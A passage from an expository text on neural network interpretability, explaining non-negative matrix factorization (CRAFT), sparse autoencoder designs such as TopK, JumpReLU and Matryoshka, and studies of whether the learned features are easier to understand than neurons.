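An image classifier has to represent images of the same class similarly by its final layers. In doing so, it may merge properties that were separate in earlier layers, which can make a group found in a late layer look incoherent. Fel and colleagues handle this by repeating the factorization. They take the 10% of crops on which the group is strongest, collect those crops' activations at an earlier layer, and run NMF on them. This splits the group into several subgroups, and the researcher doesn't have to guess the right layer in advance.

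They tested the subgroups on 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people. Participants had to pick out which of five crops came from a different group in the same class, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Experts succeeded 70% of the time with the original groups and 75% with the subgroups, a difference that could easily be chance. The others improved from 61% to 67%, which was only just statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the subgroup or the original group, both experts and non-experts chose the subgroup about three quarters of the time. These results suggest that the original groups were already fairly coherent and that splitting them helped somewhat.

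### Measuring whether the network uses a group

People may understand a group that the network ignores. CRAFT therefore assigns each group an importance score, the total Sobol index, which comes from a branch of statistics called sensitivity analysis. Fel and colleagues multiply each group's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations from the altered strengths, and pass them through the rest of the network. If Y is the resulting output and M₋ᵢ denotes the random multipliers of all groups except group i, the score is

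Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, when only group i can change. Suppose there are two groups with multipliers m₁ and m₂, and the output is 3m₁ + m₂. The first group scores 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the output were m₁ × m₂ instead, each would score about 0.57. These scores add up to more than 1 because the index counts an interaction once for every group involved.

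To check the scores, Fel and colleagues removed groups in order of importance and recorded how the network's output changed, using more than 100,000 images. The output fell faster when they followed the Sobol scores than when they used an older gradient-based score. This ablation is evidence that the highest-scoring groups affect the network's decisions. However, it applies only to the part of the activations that the groups reproduce, so if the network relied on something that NMF had failed to capture, the scores would not include it.

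Fel and colleagues also tested whether the complete method helps people predict what a network will do. Participants studied example images with the network's answers and an explanation of each, then predicted its answers on new images.

- In telling huskies from wolves, where the network had a hidden bias, participants with CRAFT were right 94% of the time. Those without explanations scored 62%, and the best of the ordinary heat maps brought people to 82%.
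- On images of leaves, which are hard for non-experts to classify, CRAFT raised accuracy from 75% to 86%.
- On two species of fox, people with CRAFT scored 52% and people without explanations 60%. None of the other methods helped either.

At least for the first task, these results are much stronger evidence than an impression that the groups look meaningful. But the experiments compared CRAFT with heat maps and an older clustering method, so they don't show that people would have done worse with an equally careful display of single neurons.

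### Where ordinary NMF stops working

CRAFT builds a separate dictionary for each class. If dirt matters for both shovels and tractors, CRAFT will find dirt twice, and nothing in the factorization links the two groups. CRAFT also needs enough images of the class. Fel and colleagues found little variation between repeated runs, but they had no guarantee that the groups were unique.

For language models, the most serious restriction is that activations must be non-negative. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of CRAFT, notes that any activation function without negative outputs will work, not just ReLU. Image networks with ReLU therefore suit the method well. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) chose CRAFT to compare with neurons in a human study, partly because its directions, unlike those of a sparse autoencoder, can't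 point into regions that ReLU activations never reach.

The residual stream of a transformer contains both positive and negative numbers. So do the neuron activations of gated MLP layers, because each is the product of two numbers that may differ in sign. Barez and colleagues warn that forcing such data into non-negative form may distort the structure researchers want to find. Most factorization work on language models has therefore used semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in D but not in Z. Semi-NMF still only adds groups together, but a positive weight in one group can now cancel a negative weight in another, so the argument that NMF produces parts no longer fully applies.

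## How does a sparse autoencoder find features, and how does it differ from factorization?

Non-negative matrix factorization separates features by allowing them only to be added together. A sparse autoencoder instead assumes that only a few features are present on any one input, which lets it find many more directions than a layer has neurons.

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on about the simplest language model that they could not explain by other means. It has one attention layer and one MLP layer, whose 512 ReLU neurons read from a residual stream of 128 dimensions. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then ran it on 40 million passages and recorded the neurons' activations at 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion vectors. The autoencoder was trained on just over 8 billion of these, using each one once. They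 shuffled the vectors so that each training step used vectors from many different passages.

Theory doesn't predict how many features such a layer has, so they trained autoencoders of many sizes and studied one with 4,096 directions most closely. The largest, with 131,072 directions, has about 134 million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the MLP layer it decomposes.

### The encoder and the decoder

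A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths f, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The second line is the general formula x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ in matrix form. The columns of W_d are the directions dᵢ, each of length one, and b_d is the constant b. Only the first line, which computes the strengths fᵢ(x), is specific to sparse autoencoders.

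The encoder first subtracts b_d, so that it works with differences from a typical vector. Training starts b_d at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Each row of W_e then takes a weighted sum of these differences across the neurons, and the corresponding number in b_e shifts the result. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a negative shift acts as a threshold. Each row therefore behaves like a neuron in an MLP layer, but calling it a unit of the autoencoder avoids confusion with the language model's neurons.

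A unit has a row of W_e, which detects a feature, and a column of W_d, which says what the feature adds to the activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, who developed the method in parallel, made the row and column identical in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They expected a feature's detector and its direction to be nearly the same, and sharing the weights halves the memory needed. Sharing didn't hurt results on the residual stream but sometimes made them worse on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues let the row and column differ. They found that when two features have similar directions, their encoder rows tilt away from each other, which helps the autoencoder tell the features apart. In a replication published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between a unit's row and its column was only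 0.5, where 1 would mean that they point the same way.

### The loss

Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise, on average over the data,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate descriptions.

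The L1 penalty falls steadily as a strength falls, which gives training a slope to follow. The number of active units, which researchers call L0, gives no such slope, because it stays constant as a strength falls from 2 to 1 to 0.1 and changes only when the strength reaches zero. The L1 penalty still favours descriptions with few active units. Earlier, the vector (4, 3) had two exact descriptions, 4 and 3 on the neurons' axes or 5 on the single direction (0.8, 0.6). Their L1 penalties are 7 and 5. A penalty on the squares of the strengths would be 25 for both, since 4² + 3² = 5².

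The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making anything sparser. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

The L1 penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths, an error called shrinkage. Suppose a vector consists of one feature at strength a, and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. If the autoencoder assigns the feature a strength of f, its loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. So even with a perfect dictionary, the autoencoder sets every strength too low, and it misses a feature entirely if its strength is below λ/2.

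This loss doesn't include the language model's predictions, so Bricken and colleagues point out that the predictions can be used to check the features. If removing a direction changes the model's output in the way the direction's description suggests, the autoencoder wasn't trained to produce that effect.

### Units that stop working

During training, some units go dead, meaning they stop responding to any input. Once a unit's weighted sum is below zero on every input, its strength is always zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so training leaves them unchanged and the unit stays dead. Barez and colleagues report that dead units can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary.

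Bricken and colleagues revived dead units by giving them inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They did this after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of the million training steps.

1. Find the units that have not been active in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors.
2. Measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen vectors.
3. For each dead unit, draw one of these vectors at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. A vector with twice the loss is four times as likely to come up.
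4. Scale that vector to length one and make it the unit's new direction.
5. Point the unit's encoder row the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the live units' rows, and set its shift to zero.
6. Clear the training algorithm's record of past updates to these weights.

The short encoder row makes the revived unit respond only weakly at first, so it disturbs the rest of the dictionary less. Each round of revivals still caused a sudden jump in the loss, and doing it too often made training fail.

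A unit that isn't dead can still be useless. Many units were active on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none of these had a recognisable meaning, whereas nearly all of the more active units did. Bricken and colleagues think the rare units are a by-product of training, not a property of the language model. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the units were very rarely active, and nearly all of them had learned the same encoder row. The number of units in a dictionary is therefore an upper limit on how many features it has found.

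### Why not search for the best description?

Researchers had been learning sparse dictionaries since the 1990s, long before they applied them to language models. Classical methods such as K-SVD alternate between searching for a good sparse description of each vector using the current directions and adjusting the directions to suit those descriptions. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single pass through the encoder, which makes it a weaker method. Bricken and colleagues chose it for two reasons.

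"Towards Monosemanticity" used an encoder partly because it scales to large datasets. A separate search for each of 8 billion vectors would take far too long, whereas the encoder needs only one matrix multiplication per vector. The paper suggests that a dictionary has to learn from a very large amount of data to cover a language model's features, and reports that the features seemed sharper with more data.

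The other was a worry that a classical method might be too strong. Finding the sparsest description in an overcomplete dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and the language model doesn't solve such problems between one layer and the next. A powerful search could therefore find features that are recoverable from the activations in principle but that the model itself can't detect. An encoder that takes weighted sums and applies ReLU can detect roughly what a layer of the model's own neurons could.

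This second argument is reasonable but gives only a rough limit, because there may be features that a later neuron could read but none does. It also applies better to deeper models than to the one they studied, which has no neurons after its only MLP layer. The argument from scale has held up better. Barez and colleagues conclude that speed is the main advantage of sparse autoencoders, and that classical methods still learn better dictionaries in some cases.

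### Three features in two neurons

The two-neuron layer that represents A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71) shows how the methods differ. Suppose the three features are equally common and always occur alone, at strength 1. The data then contain only three different vectors.

**NMF with two groups.** Only the groups (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the data exactly, for the same reason that only the dog and grass groups fitted the earlier picture. These groups are the individual neurons. NMF describes C as 0.71 of each, just as it would describe A and B occurring together, so it doesn't identify C as a separate feature.

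**NMF with three groups.** The groups A, B and C now fit exactly, but so do (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With those, C becomes

(0.71, 0.71) ≈ 0.88 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.18 × (1, 0)

Any third group works, because the first two already reproduce everything. The error is zero whichever one is used, so the result depends on where the calculation started.

**A sparse autoencoder with three directions.** The L1 penalty grows with the sum of the strengths. Using the neurons' axes, the strengths for C add up to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. Using (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), they add up to 1.06. If C has its own direction, the sum is 1. No smaller sum is possible, because the strengths are the lengths of the steps that lead from zero to the vector, and a straight line is the shortest path. The same holds for A and B, so the best dictionary consists of exactly A, B and C. Shrinkage lowers all the strengths by λ/2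 but doesn't change the directions.

That calculation assumes the encoder can compute the right strengths. With b_d set to zero, one encoder that does so has the rows (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (2.41, 2.41) and the shifts 0, 0 and −2.41. The first unit subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's, so it responds to A but not to C. The third unit adds the two activations and responds only when their sum is above 1.

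| Input | Unit for A | Unit for B | Unit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C = (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A at double strength = (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2.41 |

The first three rows are perfect. In the last row, the unit for C responds strongly although C is absent, and the reconstruction is (3.71, 1.71) instead of (2, 0). A classical search would have correctly decomposed this vector as 2 × A, with a penalty of 2.

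Changing the weights can't completely remove the problem. The vector for C lies halfway between (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), which are A and B at strength 1.41. A weighted sum of the neurons therefore gives C the average of what it gives those two vectors. If both values are below a unit's threshold, their average is too. So any unit that detects C at strength 1 also responds to at least one of A and B at strength 1.41. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, directions overlap much less, so the problem is milder, but a sparse autoencoder can still misread some inputs even when it has learned the right directions.

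The example also shows why it helps to let the encoder and decoder differ. If the encoder's rows were A, B and C themselves, the unit for C would get 0.71 from A, and the unit for A would get 0.71 from C. Each unit would need a shift of −0.71 to output zero for the wrong feature, which would reduce its response to its own feature from 1 to 0.29.

### When C is only A and B together

So far C has been a separate feature. Suppose instead that the network represents only A and B, which sometimes occur together at strength 0.71 each. The data contain the same three vectors, so the autoencoder learns the same dictionary, including a direction for C, even though C is no longer a feature of the network. The autoencoder merges the two features into one because the L1 penalty is smaller when one unit represents the combination than when two do.

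A sparse autoencoder may learn a unit for a combination of features, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls feature composition. For example, if a network represents colours and shapes separately, the autoencoder may still learn a unit for "red triangle", because it can then describe a red triangle with one active unit instead of two. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because more units are available for combinations, and giving even a rare combination its own unit lowers the sparsity penalty a little each time that combination occurs.

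*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a direction for every possible vector. This dictionary would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active unit at a time, but reveal nothing about the network. Sparsity and accuracy therefore can't be the only goals, even though the loss measures only those two things.

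NMF with two groups gets only the second case right, and the sparse autoencoder gets only the first right. No method that uses only these activations can be right in both cases, because the activations are identical. To tell the cases apart, we would need to know how the rest of the network responds to the vector (0.71, 0.71).

### The three methods side by side

The table describes neurons after ReLU, ordinary NMF as researchers have applied it to image networks, and the sparse autoencoders of Bricken and colleagues.

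| | Neurons | NMF | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Fixed by the network (512 in Bricken and colleagues' model) | Usually far fewer than the neurons (10 per dictionary for Colin and colleagues) | As many as the neurons or more (512 to 131,072) |
| Signs | Strengths never negative; each direction is one neuron's axis | Neither strengths nor directions can be negative | Strengths never negative; directions can mix positive and negative weights |
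| Sparsity | Whatever the network learned | Not required, but often a side effect of forbidding subtraction | Required by the L1 penalty |
| Data covered | Any input | One image, a set of images or one class (300 images for Colin and colleagues) | A broad sample of everything the model reads (8 billion vectors) |
| Reading a new input | Read off the activations | Keep the groups fixed and search for the best strengths | One pass through the encoder |

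Some of these differences come from how researchers have used the methods. NMF can factorize activations from many kinds of input at once, though Barez and colleagues note that it becomes computationally demanding when the dictionary is large. The differences in signs and sparsity come from the mathematics of the methods.

Colin and colleagues object, based on the difference in the row on signs, that a sparse autoencoder's directions can have negative entries, while ReLU activations are never negative. For example, an activation in the direction (0.8, −0.6) would need the second neuron to be negative.

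The objection is weaker than it looks because the autoencoder adds its directions to the constant b_d. If b_d is (1, 2), then adding the direction (0.8, −0.6) gives (1.8, 1.4), which is a possible activation vector. The negative weight means the second neuron is less active than usual when the feature is present, and a network might well represent something that way. NMF can't express this because its groups can only add. The objection matters more for steering. Adding five times the direction to b_d gives (5, −1), a state the network can never reach by itself, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally works. The objection doesn't apply to the residual stream, where activations can be positive or negative.

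### Repairing the penalty

Most sparse autoencoders released since 2024 no longer use the L1 penalty. The newer designs keep the decoder but change how the encoder determines which units are active.

Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps only the k largest values. Because this rule guarantees sparsity, the loss needs only the squared error. This removes shrinkage, and the researcher can choose the number of active units directly instead of trying different values of λ. With equal numbers of active units, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the original design, and its advantage grew with dictionary size.

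TopK also makes the units compete, which can solve the problem with (2, 0). Suppose the encoder's rows are A, B and C, there are no shifts, and k is 1. The vector (2, 0) gives the three units values of 2, 0 and 1.41. TopK keeps only the largest, so the autoencoder correctly represents the input as A at strength 2. It also gets C right at any strength. But if k were 2, the same encoder would activate both A and C for the input (1, 0), because TopK would keep the second-largest value too. Text varies in complexity, so a fixed k will be too large for some tokens and too small for others.

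Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of dead units. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the units in their autoencoders died. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, with rows and columns swapped, and added a second loss that trains dead units to predict what the live ones failed to reconstruct. In their largest autoencoder, 7% of the 16 million units were dead. In an earlier autoencoder by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, about 65% of the 34 million units were dead.

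BatchTopK relaxes the fixed limit on each token by keeping the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so tokens have k active units on average. With a batch of two tokens and k = 2, one token might have three active units and the other just one. When researchers use the finished autoencoder, they replace this selection with a single fixed threshold so that a token's active units don't depend on the other tokens in the batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports more accurate reconstruction than TopK for the same average number of active units, but does not test whether people find the units equally interpretable.

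JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. ReLU with a negative shift, by contrast, also reduces every value that passes by the size of the shift. In the A/B/C example, an encoder with the rows A, B and C and a threshold of 0.8 for each unit would output each feature at its full strength of 1, compared with 0.29 for ReLU. It would still activate C as well as A for the vector (2, 0), because each unit applies its threshold independently.

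In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU for sparse autoencoders and trained it with a penalty on L0 itself, the number of active units. Because L0 has no slope, they used a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate slope based on values very close to a threshold. In their tests on Google's Gemma 2 9B model, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK with the same number of active units.

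These three designs solve problems caused by the L1 penalty or by a fixed limit on active units. They don't solve the problem of composition, because they still reward the autoencoder for describing an input with fewer units. Barez and colleagues also warn that an autoencoder with better scores for sparsity and accuracy is not reliably more useful for other tasks.

### Keeping general features whole

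Training an autoencoder to use few active units also damages general features. Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In one with 300 units, a single unit responded to words for girls and women, including "she", "her" and names such as Lily and Sue. In one with 1,000 units, the corresponding unit no longer responded to "Lily", because a new unit responded to that name instead. The new unit's direction already includes the female part, so activating both would use an extra unit without improving the reconstruction. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who relied on the general unit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

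Bussmann and colleagues addressed this with Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the units in a fixed order and choose several sizes, say the first 100 units, the first 1,000 and all 10,000. The loss adds up the squared errors of the reconstructions from each of these sets:

Σₘ ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m units)‖²

The first 100 units have to reconstruct every input as well as they can on their own. If the unit for female words is among them, it has to activate on "Lily" even if a more specialised unit further down the list does too, because otherwise the reconstruction from the first 100 would get worse. Later units can add details.

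They tested this on artificial data with a known hierarchy, in which specific features appear only when their general feature does. In an ordinary autoencoder, the general units stopped activating when a specific feature was present. The Matryoshka version recovered nearly the right directions, and its general units stayed active. On Gemma 2 2B, it had much less absorption and less composition than other designs, but its reconstruction was slightly less accurate.

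Nesting replaces one assumption with another, that features form a hierarchy from general to specific, so Matryoshka training suits networks where they do. Suppose a Matryoshka autoencoder for the A/B/C data has three units and also has to reconstruct everything from the first two. If the pressure for sparsity is weak, the first two units will represent A and B, and C will be represented as a mixture of them, leaving the third unit unused. That is right if C is only A and B together, but wrong if C is a separate feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same features will reappear in another training run.

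### From one layer to a trillion parameters

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) combines these designs, using JumpReLU autoencoders with a form of Matryoshka training on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. The training penalises an autoencoder when its number of active units strays from a target, such as 10 or 100, rather than penalising every active unit. It also penalises units that are active too often. A selected few autoencoders had a short second round of training that rewarded reconstructions that preserve the language model's predictions. This should favour directions that affect the model's output, but it also means the predictions are no longer a fully independent check on those autoencoders. Google DeepMind (2025) released the collection in December 2025. It covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, and its largest dictionaries have about a million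 directions.

Recent work still uses different designs. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses TopK, with 50 or 100 active units, on every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest are a 27-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU on smaller Qwen models, because it did slightly better in earlier comparisons and lets the number of active units vary between tokens.

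For larger models, researchers have usually trained autoencoders on only one layer. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-unit autoencoder on activations from one late layer of GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, using 40 billion tokens. When they replaced that layer's activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. So even an autoencoder of that size missed a good deal of the information that later layers use.

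Goodfire, an interpretability company, has worked with the largest open models. Its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes the features in an intermediate layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. The company's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports an autoencoder for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire collected 3 billion activation vectors overnight, about 33 terabytes of compressed data, and used the resulting directions to steer the model's reasoning as it wrote. The report gives no measure of how much of the layer the autoencoder captures. Bricken and colleagues used more than twice as many vectors for a layer of 512 neurons, and expected that finding the rare features of a large model might require a substantial fraction of its training data.

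## Are the learned features easier to understand than neurons?

A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe a network's activations accurately using few units at a time. Training doesn't reward units for being understandable, so researchers have to check that separately. Bricken and colleagues examined four learned features in detail to show that a feature can have one clear meaning and a matching effect on the model. They then rated a random sample of features and neurons to find out how common this is.

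### The Arabic-script feature

The four features respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues chose them because a short program can recognise each kind of text, which gives an independent check on when each feature should be active. For Arabic script, the program estimates how much more likely a token is in Arabic text than in the training data as a whole.

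Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its strength is above 5. Even 25% is almost 200 times the share in the training data, but most of the weakest activations are still on other tokens. Weak activations matter less because, in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its strength.

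The feature also misses some Arabic text. In the passages Bricken and colleagues examined, it did not respond to the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another learned feature did. When the model reads a character as several tokens, the feature usually responds only to the last of them. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's strength and the program's output was 0.74. The correlation was 0.80 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The researchers attribute the low correlation for base64 mostly to their program, which also accepted hexadecimal numbers, even though the autoencoder had learned a separate feature for them.

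No single neuron could replace the Arabic feature, because even the closest neuron responds to several languages. NMF could not have found the feature's direction, because its three largest weights by magnitude are negative.

To test whether the model uses the feature, Bricken and colleagues ran passages through the model up to the MLP layer, subtracted the feature's contribution, and then ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts, such as the full stop. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at the highest strength they had observed. The model produced text that matched the feature's description instead of continuing the count. The autoencoder's training did not reward these effects, so they are good evidence that the model uses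 the feature.

### Rating a random sample

Features that a short program can check are not typical, so Bricken and colleagues sampled from the 4,096 features of their main dictionary. They excluded 168 dead features and 292 that were active on less than one token in a million, which together make up 11% of the dictionary.

Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the paper, rated the sample without knowing which units were features and which were neurons. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly may not show its other meanings, so the researchers divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. His scores reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the unit makes more likely.

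The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. This is a very large difference, but it rests on the judgement of one person who had helped develop the method. He may also have been able to guess which units were features, since he had seen many features before.

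In a larger-scale check, Claude, Anthropic's language model, read examples of text that activated a feature or neuron and wrote a description of that unit. It then used only the description to predict the unit's activations on 540 new tokens. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions matched the units' effects on the output. They gave Claude a description and a token, and asked whether the unit makes that token more likely to come next. The unit strongly promotes half of the tokens used, and the rest were random, so guessing would score 50%. Claude scored 74% for features and 58% for neurons. This is better evidence than the activation scores, because Claude had written the descriptions without seeing these effects. A description that matches both the inputs that activate a unit and the unit's effect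 on the output is unlikely to be an artifact of the examples used to write it.

### How much of the layer the features cover

A dictionary could contain thousands of clear features and still leave out most of what a layer does. To measure this, Bricken and colleagues compared the model's prediction loss in three conditions: with the layer intact, with its activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction, and with its activations set to zero. The share of the layer's benefit that the dictionary recovers is

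1 − (L_reconstruction − L_intact) / (L_zero − L_intact)

If the three losses were 3.00, 3.21 and 4.00, for example, the dictionary would recover 79%, which is the main dictionary's actual share. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 directions and a weak sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%.

The neurons would score 100% on this measure, because reading a layer neuron by neuron leaves nothing out. Learned features are therefore clearer but less complete. The missing 21% may also be hard to recover. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features that each contribute very little to the loss, so explaining what remains would take more and more features. The 79% is also not the share of the layer that people understand, since some of the features that contribute to it have no clear description.

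Cunningham and colleagues had a similar problem with Pythia-70M, a small model. When they replaced the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

### A test with hundreds of people

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people online instead of using a single rater, and 392 of them completed the experiments successfully. They compared neurons with directions from CRAFT, the NMF method described earlier, in two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw only neurons or only NMF directions.

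In each trial, nine images on the right of the screen strongly activated a unit and nine on the left hardly activated it. The participant chose which of two new images belonged with those on the right. Someone who can see what the nine images on the right have in common should usually choose correctly, while someone guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested 80 neurons in each network, with ten different sets of images for each neuron.

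In the first experiment, as in earlier studies of this kind, participants could choose the correct image without recognizing the feature. If a unit responds to fish scales, for example, the images on the right will all be of fish and those on the left might be of dogs, so a participant can choose the new picture of a fish without noticing the scales. In the later experiments, Colin and colleagues chose images for the left side with the same category labels as those on the right or, failing that, labels from the same broader category. They left out one unit because they found no match for it. After looking through the trials, they judged that the control had only partly solved the problem.

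| Experiment | Network | Category control | Neurons | NMF directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with NMF directions than with neurons in all three experiments, and the differences were statistically significant. They also did far better than chance with neurons, which seems to conflict with Jermyn's median score of 0, but the tasks were very different. Recognising which of two pictures fits a set is much easier than explaining a unit in words. Colin and colleagues took the images on the right from a unit's 150 strongest, whereas Jermyn also saw weak activations. Image networks may also have clearer neurons.

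How the researchers obtained the NMF directions limits what the comparison can show. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and factorized the layer's activations on those images into ten groups. They kept the group that was strongest on the most images. They then ranked 2,900 images by that group's strength, but they had chosen these images by the neuron's activation, taking the 2,500 that activated it most and the 400 that activated it least.

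Each comparison was therefore between a neuron and the main theme of the images that activate it. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, the group might respond only to cats, so its strongest images would look more alike. The result supports the idea that NMF can split a mixed neuron into clearer parts. It doesn't show that a single dictionary for the whole layer would be equally clear, a question Colin and colleagues leave for future research. It is also not direct evidence about sparse autoencoders, which they did not test.

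The clearer NMF directions also affected the network's answers. Their effect, estimated from gradients, was about as strong as that of the corresponding neurons in ResNet50 and slightly stronger in VGG16.

### Does the difference come from superposition?

The advantage of NMF directions grew towards the later layers of both networks. People found the neurons of ResNet50 and VGG16 about equally clear, but they found ResNet50's NMF directions clearer than VGG16's. Colin and colleagues attribute this pattern to superposition. If ResNet50 stores more features in superposition, its neurons would make its features seem less clear than they are.

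To test this explanation, they measured how far each NMF direction spreads across neurons. For a direction d in a layer of p neurons, the measure is

(√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. A direction that uses only one neuron scores 1, and one that uses all neurons equally scores 0. With four neurons, the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) scores (2 − 1.41) / (2 − 1) ≈ 0.59. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's directions are spread more widely.

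This is weak evidence for superposition. NMF had only ten groups to describe a whole layer, so it had to combine neurons that were active together, whether or not any of them had several meanings. If one neuron detected only fur and another only ears, NMF would probably still put them in one group for dogs. ResNet50's lower score could mean that its neurons act together in larger groups.

### Comparisons with other directions

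Testing whether the sparsity penalty makes features easier to understand requires comparing sparse autoencoders with other reasonable ways of choosing directions, not just with neurons. Cunningham and colleagues compared their learned features in the residual stream of Pythia-70M with four other sets of directions: the stream's own axes, random directions, directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible.

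They scored 150 directions of each kind in every layer with an automated test like Bricken and colleagues'. GPT-4 described each direction, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's activations on ten new passages, five strongly activating and five random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The autoencoder's features scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they had hardly any advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the method may work less well in later layers, or that features there are harder to describe from the input alone because their role is to affect the output. Scores also varied a lot between features. The first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the feature that scored −0.11 had the vague description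 "actions performed by a subject or object".

The residual stream's axes scored no better than random directions, which fits the argument that the stream has no privileged basis. The axes are therefore a poor substitute for neurons. In the MLP layers, which do have neurons, many learned features scored higher than the neurons. But so many other features were dead that a dictionary twice the size of the layer could have fewer than half its features active enough to score.

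Cunningham and colleagues found similar scores for dictionaries of different sizes, including some with fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions. This suggests that larger dictionaries don't score well just because each unit has less to account for. It also means that high scores are not evidence that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

In a separate test on the larger Pythia-410M, the researchers measured how many features they had to change to alter a particular behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should predict "Bob". They ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded each feature's strength. They then ran it on the original sentence and substituted the recorded strengths, a few features at a time. They needed fewer learned features than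 PCA directions to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence. Dictionaries trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity seems to help separate the parts that matter for a task. But dictionaries trained with a strong penalty could not bring the predictions as close, because their reconstructions left out more information.

### When clustering wins

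K-means, a much simpler method, beat a sparse autoencoder in a test on images. It sorts activation vectors into clusters of similar vectors and represents each cluster by its average. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) ran the test in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, using an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on small photographs.

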